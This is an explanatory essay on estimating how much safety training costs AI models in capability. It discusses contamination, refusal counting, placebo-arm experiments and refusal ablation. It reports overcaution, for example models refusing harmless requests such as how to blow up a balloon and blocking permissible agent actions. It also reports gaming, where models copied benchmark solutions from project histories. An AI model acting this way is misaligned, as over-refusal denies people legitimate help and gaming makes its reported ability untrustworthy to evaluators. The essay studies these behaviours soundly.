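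Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test, GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops solved many of the new problems. For example, Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

Memorisation explained only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but there were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B, a base model, assigned the text the lowest probability of any model tested and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were similar. The extra points from GSM8K would therefore largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison of this pair, although someone looking only at the probabilities would have expected otherwise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers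 also raised some scores indirectly, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scored best on it.

Changing the names and numbers in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a small part of the range of possible problems. A model that has learned to solve one template can solve all its variations.

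### Near-duplicates

Developers usually remove leaked questions by searching for matching strings of words, which misses questions that someone has reworded, translated or independently reinvented. Olmo 3's training data contain at least one of these semantic near-duplicates for every MBPP problem examined and for about three quarters of those from CodeForces, a programming contest site, even though its developers had tried to filter out benchmark questions.

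Training on near-duplicates of some test questions can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. Fine-tuning an Olmo 3 assistant on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, raised its accuracy on that half from 66% to about 86%. Its accuracy rose just as much on the other half but hardly changed on a different benchmark of detective stories.

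A model that has trained on near-duplicates of a test's questions may still score too high on a fresh test in the same style, because it has learned how to do that style of question. This makes this kind of contamination hard to separate from test-task training. To find out whether a loss or gain extends beyond one benchmark, a tester needs a second test of the same ability in a different form. If safety training lowers the score on MuSR but not on other tests of reasoning about stories, it has probably weakened a narrow habit.

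### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

For more than a year, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the fault, and has to fix the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

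OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not reliably solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark. Some tests required details the description never mentioned, such as a new function's name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

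The second reason is leaked solutions. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem description for at least some tasks.

The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the original repair can supply a function name that nobody could have worked out from the description, while a model that programs equally well but doesn't remember the repair fails. If safety training makes a model less likely to recite memorized code, its score on such problems will fall even though it writes code as well as before.

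OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Safety training that teaches a model not to take such shortcuts would lower its score, and a naive comparison would count this better behaviour as a capability cost.

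Broken tasks can also make a real capability loss look smaller. If 30% of the tasks are broken and neither model can pass them, a 5-point loss on the sound tasks becomes a 3.5-point loss on the whole test. Removing the broken tasks before comparing the models restores the 5 points, provided the tester identifies them without looking at which model failed them.

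## How should refused questions be counted?

A safety-trained model may refuse a harmless question even when the test's format suits the model and the answer hasn't leaked. The tester then has to decide how to count the refusal. Marking it wrong and leaving the question out both seem reasonable, but either can distort the estimate of the capability cost.

Marking a refused question as wrong treats the refusal as a lack of ability, even when the model could have answered. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two prompts that requested the same calculations for igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did the calculations when the prompt read like an engineering problem but refused when it opened with a question about how to light the compound. o3 could therefore do the arithmetic in the prompt it refused, whether or not it was right to refuse.

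Leaving refused questions out causes a different problem, because safety training then affects which questions count. Lee (2008) dealt with the same problem for wages in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of Job Corps, an American programme of free schooling and job training for poor people aged 16 to 24. An experiment assigned applicants at random to be offered a place or turned away, so the two groups started out alike. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job, so the employed people in the two groups may differ in ways that affect their pay. Similarly, if safety training makes a model refuse mostly hard questions, its accuracy on the rest goes up without any gain in ability.

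### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester gives 1,000 harmless questions to a helpful-only model (the control) and its safety-trained counterpart. The control answers them all and gets 700 right. The safety-trained model refuses 50 and gets 665 of the other 950 right.

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Control | Safety-trained model | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 700 of 1,000 (70.0%) | 665 of 1,000 (66.5%) | 3.5 |
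| Drop them for the safety-trained model only | 700 of 1,000 (70.0%) | 665 of 950 (70.0%) | 0 |
| Drop them for both models | 672 of 950 (70.7%) | 665 of 950 (70.0%) | 0.7 |

The estimate of zero capability loss comes from scoring the models on different questions. The control model got 28 of the 50 refused questions right (56%), so those questions were harder than average, and refusing them left the safety-trained model with an easier test. When both models are scored on the same 950 questions, the safety-trained model does slightly worse.

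Testing both models on the same questions also splits the 3.5 points into two parts. The safety-trained model gave 35 fewer right answers than the control. It lost 28 of these by refusing questions the control got right, and a net 7 by doing worse on questions it attempted. A developer would fix the first loss by changing what the model refuses, but that wouldn't help with the second.

The 3.5-point figure is more relevant to a customer, though a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than a refusal.

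If a benchmark includes requests that a model ought to refuse, the tester should remove them before running either model, judging each one by its wording alone. Removing a question because a model refused it would bring back the selection problem.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Measuring latent capability means estimating what the safety-trained model would have scored if it had tried all 1,000 questions. It got 665 right and refused 50, so it would have scored between 665 and 715. The control scored 700, so the latent cost is between −1.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

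These are worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds. The economist Charles Manski (1989), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied the idea to treatment effects, and he explains it at length in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992). One of his examples is a survey in which some people won't report their income. If every missing value must lie between K₀ and K₁, then

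*sm* + (1 − *s*)K₀ ≤ true average ≤ *sm* + (1 − *s*)K₁

where *s* is the share of values observed and *m* is their average. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the safety-trained model's accuracy on all the questions is at least 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% and at most 5 points more.

The interval's width is the share of answers missing multiplied by K₁ − K₀. A larger test doesn't narrow it. If the model refused 5% of a million questions, the interval would still be 5 points wide. Refusals by the control widen it further, and 10 of them in the example would add another point.

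Social scientists usually face much wider bounds, because they observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes. Manski shows that the interval for the average effect is then as wide as the outcome's full range and always includes zero. A benchmark tester can ask both models every question, so only the refused answers are missing.

Further assumptions can narrow the interval, if they are true. Taking 0.7 points as the latent cost on all 1,000 questions assumes that the safety-trained model would have lost about as much on the refused ones. Manski warns that researchers often assume missing outcomes resemble observed ones, and that the data alone can never disprove this assumption. He also considers the assumption that one treatment never does worse than another, as when doctors expect each cancer patient to live at least as long with chemotherapy as with a placebo. If safety training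 never helped with a refused question, the safety-trained model would have got at most 28 of the refused questions right, the same number as the control, and the latent cost would lie between 0.7 and 3.5 points. But this assumption rules out any gain on those questions, and the study is meant partly to find out whether safety training can produce gains.

Getting more answers is better. If rewording the 50 refused questions gets the model to attempt 40 of them, the interval shrinks to a width of 1 point. The control should get the same rewordings. Repeating the questions also helps, because a model may refuse on one run and answer on another.

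### Trimming, and why pairing often replaces it

Lee's method starts by asking about fewer people. He estimates the effect of Job Corps on the wages of those who would have had a job with or without it. When the programme raises employment, the employed people in the treated group include these workers and some who have a job only because of the programme. Nobody can tell which individuals are the extra workers, but their share of the employed treated group is

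*p* = (treated employment rate − control employment rate) / treated employment rate

Lee removes the lowest-paid fraction *p* of the treated workers and compares the rest with the control group, which gives the highest possible effect. Removing the highest-paid fraction *p* instead gives the lowest possible effect.

At week 90, the bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%, although wages were missing for about 54% of people. The interval was narrow because almost the same share of each group was working, which left little to trim. After four years, allowing for sampling error, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Horowitz and Manski's worst-case method, from *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data*, gave a range from −75% to 80%.

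Safety training usually lowers the share of questions a model answers, so the tester would trim the control's answers. If the two models in the example had received different random samples of 1,000 questions, the tester would remove 5% of the control's answers, or 50. Removing 50 wrong answers leaves 700 right out of 950, or 73.7%, and removing 50 right ones leaves 650 out of 950, or 68.4%. The safety-trained model scored 70.0%, so on the kind of question both models would answer, the effect of safety training is between a 1.6-point gain in accuracy and a 3.7-point loss.

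That is no better than the worst-case interval, because the control answered every question and all the refusals had to be trimmed. Trimming helps when both models refuse many questions at similar rates. If the control answered 70% of questions and the safety-trained model 68%, the worst-case interval would be 62 points wide and the trimmed interval about 3 points wide.

Lee's method requires monotonicity, meaning that the treatment can cause some people to be observed or cause some to go unobserved, but not both. Job Corps would violate this if it helped some people find work and persuaded others to leave work to study. For safety training, monotonicity means that the control would answer every question the safety-trained model answers. Good safety training might violate this by teaching the model to answer some harmless questions that the control refuses because they sound alarming, while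 making it refuse others that the control answers. The two models could then refuse different questions at the same rate, so Lee's method would trim nothing even though the comparison was biased.

Lee calls monotonicity fundamentally untestable in a study like his, because no one can observe the same person both with and without the programme. A tester who gives every question to both models can check it by looking for questions that only the control refused. The tester doesn't need the assumption anyway, because they can compare the models on only the questions both answered. This gives the 0.7 points in the example, without trimming. Trimming is still useful when the models receive different questions, as when a company splits its customers at random between two versions. It is also useful when a developer publishes only total scores and refusal rates.

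### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal tests consist of requests that sound dangerous but have safe answers. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 of them, written by hand in ten categories, including one for Harry Potter's criminal history. A version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying that the question was not meaningful. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words and misses the request's meaning.

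*OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 such prompts, all generated automatically. Across 32 models, safer ones tended to over-refuse more. This correlation doesn't show how much safety training increases over-refusal, because the models came from eight families and differed in many other ways. The prompts are also chosen to provoke refusals, so the refusal rates can't be applied to ordinary requests or to a mathematics benchmark.

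Refusal rates vary widely among recent models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026 and found rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The prompts came in sets of three, which asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or tightly controlled pathogen.

A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because three models didn't refuse a separate set of prompts that they should have refused. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart, yet ranked seventh by refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest prompts, which a count of refusals misses. Changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) moved refusal rates by at most 7 points for Anthropic's models, but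 by 27 to 87 points for three models from other developers. The equal-elicitation rule should therefore cover system prompts too.

In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models decide whether an AI agent's next action should go ahead. They blocked 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have blocked. About half of the scenarios were designed to trigger over-refusal, so the rate of wrongly blocked actions is probably lower in everyday use.

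Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely over-refused prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But it found that Claude Sonnet 5 over-refused more than its predecessor on a set of cybersecurity tasks, while refusing malicious requests much more reliably.

Even rare refusals matter when a model works as an agent. Weidener and colleagues point out that refusing one step can stop the whole job. If a model has a 1% chance of refusing each of 20 steps, and the refusals are independent, it will abandon about 18% of jobs.

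### When another model answers instead

Some refusals come from safeguards outside the model, such as Claude Fable's classifiers. Testers can have a weaker Claude model answer the blocked requests, or count them as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when they were counted as failures.

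The testing firm behind Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) published enough detail to count the blocked tasks in four ways. The last two rows follow from its figures:

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed to another model | 195 of 262 | 23 of 267 |
| Score including the other model's work | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Score counting those tasks as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Score leaving those tasks out | 41.8% | 86.5% |
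| Worst-case range for Fable 5.1 alone | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The classifiers blocked so many tasks on SRE Bench that the results are almost no use for estimating what Fable 5.1 could do by itself. The range on Terminal-Bench is narrow enough to be useful. None of these gaps measures the effect of safety training.

Developers can also change the safeguards without retraining. Mercor, which runs the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, found that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower when Anthropic re-released it in July 2026 with an extra cybersecurity classifier. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. Researchers who compare scores from before and after such a change could mistake its effect for an effect of training.

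### Refusing outright or helping as far as is safe

Over-refusal depends partly on what safety training teaches a model to do with a doubtful request. OpenAI tested this in an experiment published in August 2025. It trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and kept the rest of their post-training the same. One learned either to comply fully or to refuse. The other learned "safe completion": it could answer fully, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, its reward for a response to a safety-related prompt was

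*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is.

Human reviewers then compared the two models' responses to ChatGPT users' prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them innocent and some malicious:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
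|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe-completion training made the model much more helpful on these prompts and, if anything, slightly safer. The loss in usefulness therefore depends on the method of safety training as well as the amount. OpenAI had also revised its policy to allow more general information about wrongdoing, so some of the gain may come from looser rules.

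The experiment doesn't show how large the loss is under either method, because OpenAI didn't include a model without safety training. If Y(0) is that model's helpfulness, the difference between the two costs is

[Y(0) − Y(refusal)] − [Y(0) − Y(safe completion)] = Y(safe completion) − Y(refusal)

Y(0) cancels out when one capability loss is subtracted from the other, so OpenAI could measure the difference between them without knowing either one. All the prompts were safety-related, so the results don't measure performance in mathematics or coding.

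OpenAI also had a model grade responses to about 9,000 prompts for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. OpenAI averaged these grades only over responses judged safe, which brings back the selection problem. If the refusal-trained model gives some detailed but unsafe answers, the average leaves out responses that may have been among its most helpful.

The safe-completion model scored more than a point higher on malicious prompts. A bare refusal gets 1, a refusal with safety advice gets 2 and a useful alternative gets 3, so a model can gain a point or two without giving users what they asked for. The gains on benign prompts were small, which suggests the choice of method matters less for plainly harmless requests than the overall win rates imply. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher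 and was equally safe.

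## What do experiments that add or remove safety training find?

OpenAI's safe-completion experiment did not include a model without safety training. Other experiments include such a model or an approximation of one, and their results range from a loss of 39 points to a slight gain.

### The placebo-arm design

In the best design, a researcher duplicates one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from before safety training. The researcher trains both copies with the same settings and number of examples, but one copy's data include safety examples, while the other's have unrelated examples of similar length in their place. The second copy is the placebo arm, and its score minus the safety-trained copy's score is the capability cost. The researcher repeats the procedure with several random seeds because a single training run can turn out unusually well or badly.

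The placebo arm matters because fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's scores. InstructGPT lost almost 18 points on a reading test after training that contained hardly any safety material. Adding a third copy that gets no extra training splits the total change into two parts:

Y(none) − Y(safety) = [Y(none) − Y(placebo)] + [Y(placebo) − Y(safety)]

Suppose the untouched copy scores 70, the placebo arm 67 and the safety-trained copy 66. A before-and-after comparison shows a drop of 4 points, but 3 of them come from the extra training and only 1 from the safety content. The comparison can also underestimate the effect of the safety content. If the placebo arm had scored 72, the safety content would have lowered the score by 6 points, although the before-and-after drop would still be 4.

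The placebo data should resemble the safety data in everything but safety, including the language, the length of the answers and who or what wrote them. If the benchmark is a mathematics test and the placebo data are mathematics problems, the placebo-trained copy gets practice that the safety-trained copy misses. The difference in their scores is then the right figure for a developer who would otherwise have trained on mathematics problems instead of safety data, but it overstates the harm from the safety content itself.

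The swap should happen at the stage of training where the developer normally adds safety data.

### Large losses in reasoning models

The best-known recent capability losses come from reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from a Qwen chat model. They used one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples, and trained for five passes.

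Both datasets pair harmful requests with safe responses. In SafeChain, another reasoning model wrote a long, varied chain of thought before each response. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

| Model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
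|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The last column shows the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. SafeChain lowered average reasoning accuracy by 7.09 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91. The averages weight each test equally, although AIME24 has only 30 questions. Its 10-point fall with SafeChain means three fewer correct answers.

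Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other. But their experiment has no placebo arm, and several details suggest that safety content isn't the main cause of the trade-off.

DirectRefusal teaches the model to think for one sentence and then answer. A model that learns this will do badly at competition mathematics, whatever it has learned about harm. After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B did worse than the chat model it came from, which had never learned to reason at length and already refused most harmful requests. The data are also narrow, since every example is a harmful request. A suitable placebo would be training on 1,000 harmless questions, each with the same short sentence of thought and a brief answer. If that also lowered the score by 30 points, the short format would be the cause.

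Huang and colleagues tested two other reasoning models, on GPQA only, and the results support the same conclusion. LIMO32B lost 8 points after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the loss is hard to attribute to the model becoming safer. DeepSeek32B lost 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's responses, so the text was close to what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. DeepSeek32B's rate of harmful answers also fell less than s1.1-32B's. It went from 50.7% to 42.1%, and this smaller safety gain may partly explain the smaller loss.

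### Same safety content, different wording

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested the idea about familiar text. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the target model to rewrite each chain of thought and each response in its own words. They kept the original when the rewrite was too long or included comments about the task. The target model, s1.1-7B, is a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. It averaged 57.8 on four reasoning and knowledge tests before any safety training. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are two other safety datasets with written-out reasoning about each request.

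| Safety data | Average after training on the original text | Average after training on the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting reduced the loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Both versions cover the same requests and are meant to reach the same verdicts, so most of the original loss came from how the text was written. Familiarity may not be the reason, because a model asked to rewrite a one-sentence thought may also make it longer. Having a different model expand the sentence to the same length would separate the two explanations. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples already contained fuller reasoning, and length explains that at least as well as familiarity does.

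The 9- to 16-point losses that remained after rewriting could come from the safety content or from five passes of full fine-tuning on any 1,000 examples. One further run suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. The researchers trained only small add-on matrices on the rewritten DirectRefusal data and left the original weights unchanged. The model's safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning average rose 1.4 points to 59.2. With only one run, the reasoning gain could easily be chance, but a loss near 30 points is clearly avoidable.

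The number of safety examples also matters. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety score to 89.3%, and a thousand raised it to 99.5%. In a separate series, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 original examples to 16.4% as the researchers added more. Most of the safety therefore came from the first few examples, while later ones kept reducing accuracy. By the end of such a run, each further point of safety comes with a very large loss of accuracy, even if the first ten examples reduce it only a little.

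Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. After training on all 1,000 original DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 100% before.

### Removing refusals from released models

Outsiders can't retrain Llama or Gemma with the developers' safety data left out, but they can compare a released model with a refusal-ablated version, which has been altered so that it no longer refuses. Yoon and colleagues used this comparison to study how the cost differs between languages. They chose four released models and took 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests. For their main comparison, they had the prompts translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

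For each prompt, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two responses was more helpful. It saw every pair twice, in both orders, to cancel any preference for whichever response came first. The measure is

cost in language *L* = P(unaligned response preferred to aligned response | *L*)

as a percentage. A cost of 50 means the judge had no overall preference, and anything below 50 means it tended to prefer the safety-trained model.

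This measures which answers are preferred on prompts that look sensitive but are harmless. It doesn't measure benchmark skill, so a cost of 60 doesn't indicate how many mathematics problems a model can solve. Yoon and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would trigger the model's safety behaviour but still deserve a helpful answer.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages |
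|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English speakers generally lose more from safety training than English speakers do. The table shows this pattern for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, almost no difference for Llama, and the reverse for Qwen3. But the judge preferred the safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma even in the other languages, so safety training appears to have improved these models' answers in those languages, only less than in English.

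Costs below 50 may also arise because removing refusals made the answers worse. On ordinary multilingual tests, the released models outscored their refusal-ablated counterparts in 25 of 28 comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points in English and by as much as 4.8 for Gemma in Chinese. A caption in the paper wrongly describes these differences as performance drops due to safety alignment, when the released models scored higher. Using the ablated models as Y(0) would suggest that safety training raised the scores, but more likely the ablation damaged the models.

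### Is the language gap an artefact?

Damage from the removal could create a false language gap if it hurt some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues checked this with a difference-in-differences, taking the released model's lead over its ablated version on ordinary tests in each language and subtracting its lead in English. For Gemma in Chinese, this is 4.8 − 2.5, or 2.3 points. The average absolute difference ranged from 0.56 points for Llama to 1.93 for Qwen2.5.

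This comparison is reassuring but not decisive, because benchmark points and preference percentages are different units. A better check used the same judge on 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. If the language gap came only from safety behaviour, it should disappear on these prompts. It did for Qwen2.5, falling from 10.9 to −0.1, but it only shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma, so perhaps a third of Gemma's gap has some other cause.

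The judge might also reward longer answers. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap fell to 13.3 for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs each. They picked the same winner as GPT-5-mini in 88% to 93% of the cases where neither called a tie.

Refusals explain only part of the capability loss. On the test with the most borderline prompts, differences in refusal rates closely tracked differences in capability loss. On the other two tests, refusal rates hardly differed, but the judge still preferred some responses over others. When both models answered, the judge most often preferred a response because it gave more usable steps and examples or covered more of the question, which a count of refusals would miss.

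Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's pattern is reversed because its safety training largely fails to take effect outside English, leaving answers both less restricted and less safe. Their safety figures fit this explanation poorly. The released Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers was 72 percentage points lower than its ablated version's in both English and Chinese, and 65 to 71 points lower in the other languages.

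### A matched pair of Qwen models

To check the ablation method, Yoon and colleagues also trained two models of their own from Qwen3-8B-Base. Both received the same 60,000 instruction examples, spread evenly over six languages. One model's training mix also included 20,000 more examples of the same kind, while the other's included 20,000 English safety examples based on Olmo 3's published recipe. The two models differ only in those 20,000 examples, so this is a true placebo-arm experiment, though each arm had only one training run.

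| Language | Cost from the matched Qwen3-8B pair | Cost from Qwen3-32B and its ablated version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

With both methods, the cost is highest in English, and the judge preferred the safety-trained model in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The results for Chinese differ by 14 points. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's developers having done more alignment work in Chinese, while their own safety data were all in English, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The average gap between English and the other languages was also larger in the matched pair, at 16.4 points compared with 9.5. The English figures are nearly identical, but this may be partly luck, because the models differ in size and the researchers replaced one of the three prompt sets.

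(They left out Korean because the small models often wrote broken Korean.)

The safety examples made the model's English answers less popular than the placebo examples did, but made its answers in the other four languages more popular, even though the safety-trained model had seen fewer instructions in those languages. One possible reason is that the safety examples were better written. Many of the placebo examples came from volunteers or templates, and a judge might prefer the style of the safety data regardless of its content. Twenty thousand harmless English examples from the same sources as the safety data would have been a closer placebo.

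Comparing the pair also can't confirm the main finding, that safety training reduces capability more for non-English speakers. Yoon and colleagues had the resources to train only one model family, Qwen3, and they note that it is the one family where the pattern is reversed.

### When does removal mirror addition?

Let Y(R) be the score of a refusal-ablated model. Subtracting the released model's score gives Y(R) − Y(1), which equals the capability cost only if Y(R) = Y(0). This requires the ablation to reverse safety training's full effect on the score without otherwise changing it.

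If a model can answer a chemistry question but declines to, removing the refusal may reveal roughly the answer it would have given. A refusal-ablated model is therefore a reasonable tool for estimating how much usefulness customers lose to refusals.

Removing a model's refusals is a poor way to find skills it lost in safety training. If safety training damaged the model's arithmetic, removing refusals won't repair it, so both versions will make the same mistakes and the comparison will show no loss. Any new damage from the removal also lowers Y(R), which makes the estimated loss even smaller.

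Removal can also be incomplete. In English, the ablated Gemma gave unsafe answers to 84% of harmful prompts, but the ablated Llama did so for only 30%. Llama's cost of almost exactly 50 may arise partly because the two models being compared still behave alike.

Researchers could test the method directly by taking a helpful-only model, giving it safety training, removing the refusals and comparing the result with the original model. Yoon and colleagues already have the models for this. If they removed refusals from their safety-trained Qwen3-8B and its answers and benchmark scores matched those of the placebo arm, the method would be much easier to trust.

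### Safety before or after helpfulness

Experiments on training order give another reason to doubt that removing safety training reverses the effect of adding it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to act as agents, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the split differed for each of three seeds. Other models graded the safety and helpfulness of each attempt separately, from 0 to 3.

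Plaut trained some copies on safety and then helpfulness, and others in the opposite order. To measure how much of the safety training survived, he used

persistence = [S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

where S is the safety score. A value of 1 means that later helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that it wiped out the gain. On average, 84% of the gain in safety survived. The same calculation for helpfulness gave 11% in one set of runs and 4% in another, neither clearly different from zero. Training on safety last almost erased the earlier gains in helpfulness.

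A large drop in the helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean the agent became less capable, because the score doesn't measure skill. One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before safety training, the agent guessed a dose and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be, as any sensible nurse would, and its helpfulness score fell to 2 while its safety score rose to 3.

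Training for safety and helpfulness at once didn't avoid the trade-off between them. The results fell on the same downward line as the others, even though the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful. This may be because Plaut had fewer suitable examples for the combined training. He also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make safety look more durable than it is.

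Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, had found almost the opposite in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on question-answering tasks and on safety tasks, such as recognising toxic statements, in both orders and with three seeds. Question-answering training often undid earlier safety training, with losses of up to 47 points. Safety training that came second lowered capability by about 1 point or less in six of the nine pairs of tasks, and by between 7 and 17 points in the other three.

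Accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 17 points after training on a test of social bias but didn't fall after training on toxic statements. Ung and colleagues suspect that similarity between the tasks' formats helps preserve earlier skills. Their experiment lacks a placebo, which would be a second task unrelated to safety. Training on school science and then on commonsense questions, for example, would have shown how much training on any second task reduces accuracy on the first.

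These two studies differ in their models, training methods and definitions of safety, so they don't establish a general rule about which goal should come first. They do show that the same data can reduce capability by very different amounts depending on the order of training. A developer who adds safety data last and measures a large capability loss should try mixing the data in earlier before concluding that safety requires giving up that much capability.

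### Safety data in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* reports experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, either throughout training, only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage at the end. They then gave every model the same post-training.

| When the documents were added | Average on seven capability tests | ARC Easy (school science) | MMLU (academic knowledge) |
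|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49 | 85 | 53 |
| Throughout | 45 | 74 | 51 |
| Midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 47 |
| Extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 47 |

A reduction of 2 to 4 points isn't trivial for models that average 49, though the researchers describe it as minimal. Scores on some tests fell much further, including an 11-point drop on school science when the documents appeared throughout. MMLU scores fell by 6 points in two of the three versions, even though the paper suggests that academic knowledge held steady.

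It is unclear whether the safety content caused any of this. The researchers trained each version only once, using about 20,000 hours of chip time per run, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance. They suggest that adding any text to a mixture already tuned for benchmarks might lower the scores. A placebo arm with the same amount of synthetic text on a neutral subject would test that. They had also trained a model on a similar quantity of documents about AI systems behaving badly, but their main table of capability results omits this useful comparison.

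After post-training, models that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 15.2% for models that had seen them only at the end. The second group used about a tenth as much synthetic text and scored 2 points higher on capability. If these results held up over several seeds, developers could get most of the benefit without a new pretraining run.

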